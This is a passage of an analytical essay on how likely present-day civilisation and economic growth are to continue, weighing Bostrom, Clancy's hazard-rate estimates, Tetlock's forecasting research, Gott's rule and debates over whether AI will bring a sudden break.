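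Bostrom does not consider that research might gradually decline because fewer people do it or because it becomes less rewarding. He argues that humanity would overcome ordinary difficulty given enough time, but success depends on the total amount of research, which could be small even over unlimited time. If research effort fell by 1% a year forever, all future research would add up to only about a century of work at today's level. If a posthuman condition required two centuries' worth, humanity would never reach it, even without a physical limit, a complexity barrier or a decision to stop. The conjecture would still hold, because research would effectively have ceased, but technology would have plateaued.

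### Why Baum and colleagues expect the status quo to end

Baum and colleagues sort possible futures into four classes: status quo, catastrophe, technological transformation and astronomical trajectories, the last of which take civilisation beyond Earth. They think a scenario outside these classes is unlikely, though one future can belong to several. For example, a new technology might cause a catastrophe or make it possible to settle space.

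Some writers doubt that the status quo will persist, for reasons that apply on very different timescales. The Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in a few hundred million to a few billion years. These writers think the present civilisation is unlikely to last even one billion years, because major extinction events have been fairly frequent in the Earth's history. Surviving into the far future may require transformative technology or settlements in space, and either would end the status quo. These writers also expect some major transformation relatively soon, because technology and society are changing quickly and because agriculture and industry have transformed civilisation before.

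The astronomical and geological reasons are close to certain, but they hardly matter for the next few centuries. If an extinction event came once every 100 million years on average, the chance of one in the next century would be about one in a million. The case for expecting an earlier end therefore depends on rapid change and the two historical precedents.

Baum and colleagues admit that they may underestimate how durable the present order is. Past upheavals may no longer be a good guide, civilisation may be good at avoiding or absorbing catastrophes, and radical technologies and space travel may prove hard to achieve. But they think it at least as possible that they overestimate its durability, since people inside a dominant civilisation may think it sturdier than it is.

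Some writers use agriculture to illustrate how much civilisation may owe to favourable circumstances. Humans have had similar mental abilities for about 250,000 to 300,000 years, yet farming arose only in the last 10,000, during a warm period with an unusually stable climate. This suggests that civilisation was hard to start, but people who already have crops, industry and written knowledge might cope with a climate in which nobody would have invented farming.

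### How a yearly risk adds up

Bostrom ends by arguing that the longer the period, the less likely it is that technological civilisation will stay within the human condition throughout. Extinction is permanent, so the chance that it has happened can only rise over time. The chance that humanity has at some point become posthuman also rises, although a posthuman civilisation might later revert.

The simplest version of this argument assumes a constant yearly hazard rate, h. Continuity then lasts t years with probability

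(1 − h)^t

For any h above zero, this falls towards zero as t increases. How quickly it falls depends on h, which is hard to estimate.

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024), a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, compares what faster science adds to health and income with the danger that it makes engineered pandemics easier to cause. To add up these effects over time, he had to estimate how long historical trends would remain a useful guide. He calls the period in which they do the current "epistemic regime" and assumes a constant yearly probability of remaining in it. Transformative AI, extinction or nuclear war could end the regime, and so could any change that made the effects of policy too hard to forecast.

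He derived one pair of rates from the median answers in a forecasting tournament. The participants were subject experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events in the near term. For the superforecasters, his calculation runs as follows:

1. They gave a 9.04% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, meaning an event that kills at least 10% of humanity.
2. Clancy removed engineered pandemics, which he models separately and to which they gave 0.85%. This leaves 1 − (1 − 0.0904) / (1 − 0.0085) = 8.26%.
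3. He added the 2.75% chance they gave that world output would grow by more than 15% in at least one year by 2100, which he treats as a sign of transformative AI. The total chance of leaving the regime is then 11.01%.
4. He spread this evenly over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100. The yearly chance of remaining is (1 − 0.1101)^(1/77), or about 99.85%.

The experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 20%, the chance of one caused by an engineered pandemic at 4%, and the chance of growth above 15% at 25%. The same calculation gives a 41.67% chance of leaving the regime by 2100, or a 99.3% chance of staying in it each year. Most of the gap between the two groups comes from their views on growth.

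Clancy repeated the calculation with extinction in place of catastrophe, which gives 99.95% for superforecasters and 99.54% for experts. He suspected that all these rates were too high, because the regime could end in other ways. He chose 98% for his own model, based on yearly risks of 1.6% for transformative AI, 0.08% for extinction from other causes and 0.3% for a major economic break, which add up to about 2%.

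| Yearly chance of remaining | Basis | 50 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.95% | Superforecasters, extinction or rapid growth | 98% | 95% | 61% |
| 99.85% | Superforecasters, catastrophe or rapid growth | 93% | 86% | 22% |
| 99.54% | Experts, extinction or rapid growth | 79% | 63% | 1% |
| 99.3% | Experts, catastrophe or rapid growth | 70% | 50% | 0.09% |
| 98% | Clancy's own assumption | 36% | 13% | under 0.001% |

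Over ten thousand years, even the highest of these rates leaves a chance of less than 1%. But the tournament's forecasts stop at 2100, so the last column extends them by more than nine centuries. Clancy himself warns that extrapolating them over hundreds of years may be inappropriate.

### If the risk falls

Bostrom writes that a pattern of recurrent collapse must eventually break unless the chance of breaking out of it shrinks to zero fast enough. The same mathematics applies to any kind of continuity, so the probability of continuity need not fall to zero if the hazard rate declines fast enough.

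Suppose the yearly risk starts at the experts' rate of 0.7%, and each year's risk is 99% of the previous year's. The total future risk then adds up to about a century of risk at the starting rate, so continuity has roughly a 50% chance of lasting forever. If the risk declined more slowly, to half its starting level after 100 years, a third after 200 and so on, continuity would be certain to end eventually. It would still have about a 19% chance of lasting a thousand years, compared with 0.09% at a constant rate.

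Bostrom gives several reasons why the danger of extinction might decline after the next few centuries. Superintelligent machines could help civilisation foresee threats, colonies in other solar systems could survive a disaster on Earth, and humanity might by then have lived through the most dangerous inventions. In the first two cases, though, the change that makes humanity safer also ends business as usual, and in the third, revolutionary technologies have already arrived.

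Bostrom suggests one more promising route to a lasting plateau, in which a very stable political system preserves itself through surveillance and control of the population. Such a system could halt technological progress for a very long time. However, few people would recognise it as a continuation of present institutions, and by his own account such thorough control might count as posthuman.

Uncertainty about the hazard rate also makes long continuity more likely than the average rate implies. If Clancy's annual figures of 99.85% and 99.3% are equally likely to be right, the chance of continuity over a thousand years is the average of 22% and 0.09%, or about 11%. Averaging the two annual figures first gives only 1.4%. The results differ because a civilisation that has lasted a thousand years probably faced the lower risk from the start, so its survival is a reason to expect less risk afterwards.

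### What counts as a break

These calculations also depend on which events count as ending continuity. If only extinction or rapid growth counts, the forecasts of Clancy's superforecasters imply a 61% chance of a thousand unbroken years. Including catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity reduces it to 22%. Clancy doubts that such a catastrophe would permanently change civilisation's course, and notes that a few years of 15% growth might be followed by a plateau. The 0.3% that he allows for economic breaks is based on a shift in the productivity trend in the 1930s, which many people would not count as the end of business as usual. It is the only such shift since 1700 in the research he cites.

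Baum and colleagues define the status quo more broadly than Bostrom in some respects. They would call a world where new technologies had eliminated poverty and disease an excellent version of the status quo. Bostrom's strongest conclusion concerns only stasis near today's level. A much richer and healthier world with many familiar institutions could still exist between that level and a posthuman condition. He notes, for instance, that liberal democracy could be the final form of government even if the human condition did not last.

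A break may also be temporary. The formula gives the chance that no break occurs in t years, which can be much lower than the chance that civilisation resembles today's after t years. Suppose civilisation lasted a thousand years on average before each collapse and then took 500 years to recover. It would spend two-thirds of its time in a state like today's until extinction or transformation ended the cycle.

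Writers disagree about how often civilisation would recover from a collapse. Bostrom finds it hard to imagine a plausible collapse that humanity survives but can never rebuild from. Baum and colleagues tentatively consider survivors about as likely never to regain industry as to regain it, partly because the British industrial revolution may have depended on unusual historical circumstances.

### Arguing by elimination

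Bostrom rejects a plateau largely by arguing that each possible cause is unlikely. This works only if his list of causes is complete and each rejection is sound. Even small doubts add up, because if physical limits, problems too hard to solve and a decision to stop each had an independent 10% chance of causing a plateau, the chance that at least one would cause it would be about 27%.

His strongest reply is that a plateau would require every route to a posthuman condition to be blocked. If there were five routes, each with an independent 50% chance of being permanently closed, the chance that all five were closed would be about 3%. But the obstacles may not be independent. A long decline in research would hold back both biotechnology and AI, so the chance of a plateau could be close to the chance of that decline.

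If Bostrom or Baum and colleagues have left a way for civilisation to collapse or be transformed off their list of futures, continuity is even less likely than they suppose. Their conclusion is weaker only if they have overlooked, or too quickly dismissed, ways for civilisation to carry on, such as a gradual decline in research.

### From ten thousand years to fifty

The distant future can be easier to predict than the near future. Bostrom gives the example of a traveller who could be almost anywhere an hour into her journey but will certainly have arrived after five hours. Someone can likewise be nearly sure that business as usual will end within ten thousand years while having little idea whether it will end in this century.

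The argument that a break is almost certain in the long run is little help in estimating the chance of continuity over the next fifty years. A yearly risk of 0.1% and one of 2% both make a break within ten thousand years almost certain, but the chance of continuity over fifty years is 95% at the lower rate and 36% at the higher one.

Bostrom separates the claim that an abrupt technological transition will happen from the claim that it will happen within a few decades. He notes that the expected date had been moving back by about a year every year. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive in the twentieth century. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge expected humans to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and in 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted a technological singularity around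 2045. No such machine had arrived by 2000, so anyone who inferred in 1965 that the transition was near because it was inevitable would have been wrong.

Forecasts for the next fifty years depend mainly on the present hazard rate, and much of the disagreement about that rate concerns AI. Clancy estimates that transformative AI accounts for 1.6 of the 2 percentage points of yearly risk. Without the risk from AI, the chance that the current regime will last another fifty years would rise from 36% to about 83%.

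## Why treat continuity as the default?

A forecaster who knows nothing about AI can still estimate the hazard rate from how often changes that experts expected in the past came about. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has collected much of this evidence since the 1980s, and it favours starting from the status quo.

### What the forecasting record supports

In the study behind his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock collected some 28,000 predictions from experts, who rated three possible outcomes for each question. Jason Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, gives the example of GDP growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than algorithms that "automatically predicted more of the same", according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. More sophisticated statistical models beat the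 experts by a wide margin, according to Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*.

In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock says that experts struggle to beat simple extrapolation on some kinds of question, though he does not conclude that they are useless. His team later entered a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, as the Good Judgment Project. Collins writes in *Better forecasting* that the project's best forecasters first asked for the base rate of an event and only then considered what was particular to the case. Their approach suggests treating the status quo as a first estimate, which evidence can move a long way.

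The share of questions that end in no change depends heavily on who writes them. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the organisers of the Good Judgment tournament picked questions to which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, so they left out most of the changes that nobody expected. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, included a variable only if its base rate of change over 25 years was between 5% and 25%. Someone who always answered "no change" would therefore have been right 75% to 95% of the time, but mainly because of how the researchers chose the questions.

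### From months to a century

The Good Judgment questions lasted from about a month to a year. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) said that superforecasters were about as accurate 400 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were 80 days ahead, and that the tournament had not tested anyone much further out. In his earlier work, hardly anyone did appreciably better than chance when forecasting five years ahead, and those who did were no better than simple extrapolation.

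If nobody can beat extrapolation at five years, experts add little to it, but extrapolation could still be wrong most of the time. Such a result is therefore limited evidence for continuity. A forecaster looking a century ahead may do best to start from the status quo and still have no reason to give it a 95% probability.

Tetlock and colleagues tested forecasts at longer range. They took predictions from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change, and scored them after the last 25-year questions ended in 2022. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster over time for borders, where expertise had not helped at short range. The team chose slow-moving variables to give forecasters a reasonable chance, and they warn that the samples were small and the schedule rushed. Technology changes faster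 than borders, so these results are little guide to forecasting it. In 1997 they also asked about nuclear war over the next 50 and 100 years, and the last of those questions will stay open until 2097.

People also tend to underestimate how quickly risk adds up. Tetlock and colleagues describe forecasters who might give an event a 50% chance within five years, 60% within ten and still 60% within 25. Others treat a risk of 1% a year as 1% a century, when it compounds to 63%. Forecasters make the same mistake if they learn from short-term questions that "no change" is usually right and then apply that confidence to a whole century.

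Even when "no change" is the right answer to almost every question on a list, the world can still change a great deal. Tetlock recalled that experts whom RAND brought together in the 1960s predicted permanent lunar bases, a single cure for cancer and an accidental nuclear war between the superpowers, none of which had happened by 2015. They missed the rise of China, the collapse of the Soviet Union and the internet. A sceptic who rejected all their predictions would have scored very well without foreseeing any of these changes. If 100 independent upheavals each have a 2% chance, it is right to bet against each of them, but the chance that none occurs is only 13%.

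Long familiarity with the status quo can make this worse. Tetlock repeats an observation by John McLaughlin, a former deputy director of the CIA, that analysts new to the case were the first to recognise that East Germany was disintegrating, and the veterans were the slowest.

### Gott's rule

Forecasters who want a numerical estimate for a century need a rule that does not depend on short-term questions. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published one in *Nature* in 1993 that uses only how long something has already lasted.

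Suppose that a state of affairs has lasted T years and will last L years in total. If we are observing it at a random moment in its life, the fraction that has passed, T/L, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. It will last at least t more years if L is at least T + t, which is the same as saying that the fraction is at most T/(T + t). The probability is therefore

T / (T + t)

Gott had tried this on the Berlin Wall, which he visited in 1969, when it was eight years old. There was a 50% chance that he was in the middle half of its life, in which case it would stand for another third to three times its age, or 2⅔ to 24 years. It fell 20 years later, within that range.

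Laplace's much older rule of succession gives nearly the same result. It assumes that something has the same unknown chance of surviving each year, and treats every value of that chance as equally likely at the outset. After n years of survival, the probability of m more is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). If modern economic growth has lasted 200 years, the probability that it lasts another 100 is 66.8% under Laplace's rule and 66.7% under Gott's.

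The result depends far more on what the forecaster treats as having lasted. The last column uses the 8,200 years from Karnofsky's calculation about atoms.

| What has lasted | Years so far | 100 more years | 1,000 more | 8,200 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid growth since 1950 | 76 | 43% | 7% | 0.9% |
| Modern growth | 200 | 67% | 17% | 2.4% |
| Farming | 10,000 | 99% | 91% | 55% |

These figures are compatible because they concern different questions. It could well be 99% likely that people will still farm in 2126 and only 43% likely that the economy will have kept up its post-war pace. A forecaster cannot apply the 99% from the last row to growth, because a reference class is suitable only if its members have the property that is expected to continue. For most of those 10,000 years, output grew by far less than 1% a year, before the industrial revolution raised the rate.

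With that restriction, the middle row is probably the fairest starting point for growth of a few percent a year. It gives odds of two to one in favour of continuity through the coming century. Over fifty years it gives 80%, compared with 95% for a yearly risk of 0.1% and 36% for a yearly risk of 2%. It also puts the chance of another 8,200 years at about one in 40, which is consistent with Bostrom's and Karnofsky's conclusions about the far future but doesn't rely on physics.

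Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet over a shorter period. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if the world economy changes dramatically, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. He believes his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period. Gott's rule also implies that he starts out more likely to lose, because it gives modern growth a 91% chance of lasting another 20 years.

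But the rule applies only to someone with no other relevant information. A wedding guest should not infer that an hour-old marriage will probably end by tomorrow, because the guest came to see it begin. Information about AI matters in the same way. Evidence that is five times as likely if a break is coming as if one isn't would lower a 67% credence in continuity to 29%.

### Do we live at a special time?

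Some people think the starting probability of a break is so low that ordinary evidence could not overcome it. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, the essayist Freddie deBoer asks how likely it is that anyone now alive will see the most important period in human history. He assumes that the species will last 300,000 years, of which 250,000 have passed. A 100-year life covers 0.033% of that span (he mistakenly writes 0.33%). He adds that people tend to think their own time important, and that growth and invention slowed markedly about 50 years ago. He concludes that expecting AI to remake civilisation soon is an extraordinary claim, which needs extraordinary evidence.

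Scott Alexander replies in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* that this calculation works only for events that are equally likely in every year, such as asteroid strikes. He thinks humanity came closest to destroying itself during a Soviet false alarm in 1983, which was within deBoer's lifetime. By deBoer's calculation, that timing would be an astonishing coincidence, but few people find it astonishing, because nuclear weapons did not exist for most of human history.

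Some events depend on how many people are alive. About 7% of all the humans who have ever lived are alive today, so that is roughly the chance that the greatest playwright so far is among them. Inventions depend on technical and economic progress, which is even more concentrated in recent times. World output has risen from about $40 trillion to $120 trillion a year since deBoer was born, which is two-thirds of all growth in absolute terms. Alexander prefers to count proportional growth, so that a tenfold improvement in farming counts equally whenever it occurs. He estimates that about 20% of proportional growth has happened in deBoer's lifetime, or 15% if he uses productivity, which shows deBoer's slowdown most clearly. He chooses 15% and doubles it because there have been two changes of the largest kind, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. This gives a chance of around 30% that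 one occurs in a given modern lifetime.

That figure is rough and may be too high. Roodman's series starts in 10,000 BC with output of about $1.6 billion, and the rise from $40 trillion to $120 trillion is only about 10% of the proportional growth since then. The series also begins at about the same time as farming, so it arguably contains only one such revolution, not two. If revolutions occur in proportion to growth, one or two over that period would imply a roughly 16% to 30% chance of another during a century of 2% growth.

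Alexander's objection to deBoer succeeds. History can contain many major breaks, so the claim that one is coming does not require ours to be the most important time ever. Measuring history by progress rather than by the calendar lowers the chance of continuity over the next century from over 99% to between 70% and 84%. Gott's rule gives 67%. Continuity is still more likely than not under all of these methods, but good evidence about AI could overturn any of these estimates. In Alexander's analogy, a baby has a 0.05% prior chance of being born in Los Angeles, but should disregard that number if it can see the Hollywood sign from the window.

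In February 2026 deBoer offered Alexander a bet that the US economy would stay "normal" for three years. *zeshen's shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists some of the conditions, all of which must hold for deBoer to win. For instance, unemployment must be no higher than 18%, and real output must be no more than 30% below or 35% above its starting level. The upper limit allows growth of about 10% a year, so deBoer could win even if the economy grew faster than at any time since the Second World War. He explained that he had to set wide limits because the pandemic, which had nothing to do with AI, had pushed unemployment to 15%.

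In *AI and the Economy*, the economist Arnold Kling called it rash to include the condition that no occupational category may lose half its jobs, because some categories are tiny. Setting that condition aside, he gave deBoer about a 60% chance of being right, but expected many or all of the limits to be exceeded within six or eight years. His doubts rest on what he thinks AI can do, a question that no rule about durations can settle.

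### AI as a normal technology

The most developed argument that AI itself will not bring a sudden break is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean that people will remain in control of AI and that its largest effects will take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not imply that AI's effects will be minor.

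Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of new methods from the development of useful products, and both from the adoption of those products. Methods can improve very quickly without speeding up adoption. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a widely used hospital program for predicting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases when independent researchers checked it. They also warn against reading too much into tests. Passing the bar exam shows little about whether an AI system can practise law, because lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions.

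In their September 2025 guide to the essay, they gave an example of slow adoption. Almost a year after OpenAI had released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users were using them on a given day. But a barrier to adoption can disappear quickly. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and began choosing the model automatically, the share rose to 7% almost at once.

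Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, answered the essay in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They observed that doctors, lawyers and programmers had started using chatbots on their own, without waiting for their institutions to approve them or reorganise. More importantly, AI companies can use AI in their own research, which hospital regulators do not oversee. If that research sped up greatly, AI could become far more capable before the rest of the economy had absorbed earlier versions. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this because they think AI research also depends on slow feedback from real use.

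The historical comparison is imperfect because a dynamo could not redesign a factory, while sufficiently capable AI could do part of the work of installing itself by rewriting software, retraining staff and running trials. That would shorten the delay, though no one knows by how much, and it would not remove delays caused by law, distrust or the time it takes to build things.

The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. In a joint statement in *Asterisk* magazine in November 2025, they agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until it can do nearly everything people can, and that it would stop being one if companies built and deployed such a system in the near future. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for continuity therefore depends partly on when such systems arrive, as well as on how slowly organisations change.

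Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, argues that history has no example of a true singularity. Writing, printing, the Black Death, the industrial revolution and nuclear weapons were all enormously disruptive, but societies eventually brought each of them under new norms and institutions. This gives little support to business as usual in the sense that present institutions and growth rates will last, because his list includes the industrial revolution, the standard example of a break.

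### Thorstad's case against runaway growth

The fastest route to a break would be a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) disputes the growth assumptions behind this idea. He defines the hypothesis as the claim that the intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by several orders of magnitude. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence grows a thousandfold in under 18 months. At 2% a year, the same increase would take almost 350 years. Like deBoer, Thorstad asks for extraordinary evidence, but he gives more specific reasons.

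One reason to expect continuity is that good ideas become harder to find. Research has been compared to fishing in a pond where people catch the slow fish first. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of research yielded more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. The computer chip industry had to increase its research effort 18-fold to keep chips improving at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014. AI systems that do research would face the same difficulty.

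Diminishing returns do not settle the matter, however, because in a feedback loop the number of researchers also grows. Thorstad's own example shows how much this matters. Write A for the capacity of a chip and E for research effort, and suppose that the growth rate of A is proportional to

E × A^(−b)

where b measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Chip capacity doubled about every two years, or 21.5 times in that period, while the effort needed for steady growth doubled about 4.2 times. So b is about 4.2/21.5, or 0.19, and each doubling of capacity made further progress about 14% harder. Now suppose that AI running on the chips does the research, so that E doubles whenever A does. The growth rate is then proportional to A^0.81, and each doubling of capacity raises it by about 75%. Progress accelerates even though ideas keep getting harder to find.

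This calculation is generous to the singularity hypothesis, because doubling the number of researchers seldom doubles progress, and making better chips also takes factories, materials and experiments. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is therefore the stronger one. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but not the remaining tenth, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. But a tenfold speed-up in AI research would still compress a decade of progress into a year, so a bottleneck of that size would prevent infinite growth while leaving plenty of room for a break from past trends.

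The larger limitation is that Thorstad argues against something much more extreme than the end of business as usual. AI could do most paid work, and perhaps push growth above 30% a year, without being as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice. He separates his target from various weaker economic claims, which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration. A reader could accept every step of his argument and still expect transformative AI this century.

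### Testing the status quo on AI

Some of the dated predictions that forecasters have made about AI can now be checked. The best-known set comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which is also the source of Clancy's figures for catastrophe and rapid growth. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. They answered 59 questions, with dates from 2024 to 2100. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers paid for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. Because the outcomes of long-range questions would not be known in time to award prizes, they scored some of those answers by how well participants predicted other people's forecasts.

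In 2025 the institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which checked the forecasts on questions that had since been resolved. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group had given to AI results at least as good as those achieved by mid-2025.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
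| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters, whose strength is respecting base rates, did worse here. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions that had resolved. Both had also expected too much progress in some climate technologies, such as green hydrogen, so they did not always underestimate technological change.

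The institute reported in 2026 that recent results suggest the median member of its panel of AI experts is still substantially underestimating progress. For example, the median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 on the hardest tier of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% on an earlier set of problems. The two sets may differ in difficulty, so the comparison is not exact, but the gap is large.

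These failures count against one kind of status-quo forecasting. A forecaster who expects scores to stay near their present level will keep being surprised by a technology that improves every few months. Extrapolating the trend should work better, and Tetlock's research on experts supports doing so. For AI, continuity means further rapid progress, which could end business as usual elsewhere.

However, forecasters who were wrong about benchmarks are not necessarily wrong about society. Developers train their systems to do well on well-known tests, which have clear answers and require nobody's permission to take. The same abilities will change the growth rate of the world economy only if they become reliable products, organisations adopt them, and the work they speed up was what limited output. Forecasters could underestimate test performance and still be about right, or even too optimistic,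 about these later steps. The institute also found no clear relationship between participants' short-run accuracy and how much existential risk they expected in the long run.

By a rough calculation, the benchmark results should raise the forecast of rapid growth by 2100 from about 14% to 19% for someone who trusted the superforecasters and the experts equally in 2022. The 14% is the average of the superforecasters' 2.75% and the experts' 25%. Because the same faster progress lies behind all four results in the table, they are not independent, and it is safer to treat them as one piece of evidence. On average, they were about 2.5 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters', which raises the weight on the experts from 50% to 72% and the combined forecast to 19%.

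The true adjustment could be larger, since the experts were also surprised and their 25% is not an upper limit. It could also be smaller if skill at predicting test scores has little to do with skill at predicting the economy. Either way, the forecaster needs a view about how test scores turn into growth, which the benchmark record does not provide.

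## Does the answer depend on how the possible futures are listed?

Gott's rule derives a starting probability from how long something has lasted. A forecaster who distrusts it could instead list the possible futures and apply the principle of indifference, which gives outcomes equal probability when nothing favours one over another. The principle works well for dice because everyone agrees that a die has six faces.

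Forecasters list the possible futures differently, so giving every future on a list equal weight produces different probabilities for business as usual. Baum and colleagues sort futures into four classes, one of which is the status quo, so it would get 25%. That would fall to 17% if they had split catastrophe into war, pandemic and ecological collapse. Karnofsky's three outcomes (stagnation, explosion and collapse) leave out growth at today's rate, so it would get 0%. Neither source assigns equal weights. Karnofsky left out steady growth because he had already argued that it must end, so a forecaster who spread probability evenly over his list would adopt that conclusion without weighing the argument.

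The same problem arises if the list is replaced with a measured quantity. Suppose a forecaster knows only that average growth over the next fifty years will be between 1% and 30% a year. If every growth rate in this range is equally likely, the chance of growth below 5% is 14%. But the same range can be expressed as doubling times of 2.6 to 70 years, and if every doubling time is equally likely, the chance of growth below 5% is 83%. Growth rates and doubling times describe the same economies, and indifference gives no reason to prefer either.

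### Two futures against twenty

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), written for an Open Philanthropy contest, is an example of how much a list can change a probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders define transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they set at $25 an hour.

They ask the reader to imagine a loaded 20-sided die. The chance of rolling a 20 is 50% if the possible outcomes are "20" and "not 20", and 5% if each face counts as an outcome. They find 5% more natural, and think transformative AGI by 2043 is more like the die than a coin. They then list 20 futures without transformative AGI by 2043 and two with it. Weighting all 22 equally gives it a 2/22, or 9%, chance. They admit that someone who listed 20 futures with transformative AGI and two without could just as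 well start from 91%.

The example shows, as they intended, that a very low forecast is not necessarily more confident than one of 20% or 50%. But they then say it would be rash to expect transformative AGI in 20 out of every 100 possible futures, because there are so many other futures to allow for. The number of other futures can't be evidence for this, because their example also shows that it depends on who writes the list. For instance, three of their 20 futures have cheap AGI but too few chips, for three different reasons, and another writer could have listed them as one.

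A future without transformative AGI is also not necessarily business as usual. In ten of the 20 such futures, somebody invents AGI, but it is too expensive, arrives too late or meets some other obstacle. Three more involve a severe pandemic or a third world war. If business as usual means no AGI and no such catastrophe, at most seven of the 22 futures qualify. With equal weights, that gives it a probability of at most 32%, whereas counting all 20 would give 91%. If business as usual requires only a constant growth rate, a few of the ten could also qualify, such as the future in which AGI costs too much to replace most workers.

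### How lists change people's judgements

Few forecasters apply the principle of indifference on purpose, but experiments suggest that it influences them anyway. The psychologists Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, argue that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. In their theory, each description has some amount of support, s, and people judge the probability of A as opposed to B to be

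s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A more detailed description of the same event usually has more support. "A traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" covers the same deaths as "an accident", but people tend to judge it more probable. Describing a hypothesis in more detail therefore raises its judged probability and lowers that of the alternative. Suppose continuity has a support of 6 and "a radical break" has 4, which gives continuity a probability of 60%. If the question instead names AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and this raises the support for a break to 8, the probability of continuity falls to 43%.

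Fox and Rottenstreich tested a related effect in 2003. They asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the coming week, which suggests two outcomes. They asked others how likely it was that the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven. According to the summary of their results in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025), 49% of answers to the many-outcome wording across three such questions were one divided by the number of outcomes, compared with 19% of answers to the two-outcome wording.

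The seven-day wording might just make any event sound less likely. To check, Fox and Rottenstreich asked about the chance that the hottest day would fall on a weekday. Equal weights on the seven days give 71%, and equal weights on two outcomes give 50%. This time the seven-day wording raised the average estimate, to 72% from 61% with the two-outcome wording. The effect also appeared when people had relevant information. After reading part of a recommendation letter for a job applicant, they put the median chance of an offer at 40% with the two-outcome wording and 23% with the other.

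These studies were small, with 42 to 144 participants each. Ding and Feldman repeated them with 603 Americans online and again found the effect, though weaker, for the weather, a sports title and the job offer. They found no consistent effect on estimates of whether one company's shares would rise more than those of 29 others. In the original experiment, 23% of participants bet on those shares with the two-outcome wording and 11% with the other wording, but the repeat found no consistent effect on willingness to bet either. It is therefore unclear whether the way people list outcomes changes their actions as well as their estimates. The estimate and the bet concerned the same shares, so the problem could also lie with that example.

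Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, suggest that people start by giving every listed event the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. In their five studies, people who knew more about the subject showed less of this bias, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed some. The bias may be especially large in forecasts of whole centuries, since nobody has much experience of making them.

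A simple model shows what it could do to continuity. Suppose that a stated probability is

w × (equal share) + (1 − w) × (underlying belief)

where the equal share is what the principle of indifference would give and w is how strongly it pulls. A forecaster with an underlying belief of 70% in continuity and a w of 25% would state 65% if the list has one kind of break, 59% if it has three and 55% if it has nine. If the list instead has three kinds of continuity and one break, the same forecaster would give continuity 71% in total.

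### Multiplying the steps to transformation

Some forecasters estimate the chance of a transformation and assign the remaining probability to continuity. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders get their main result by listing ten steps that must all succeed for transformative AGI to exist by 2043 and estimating the probability of each, assuming the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
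| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
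| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

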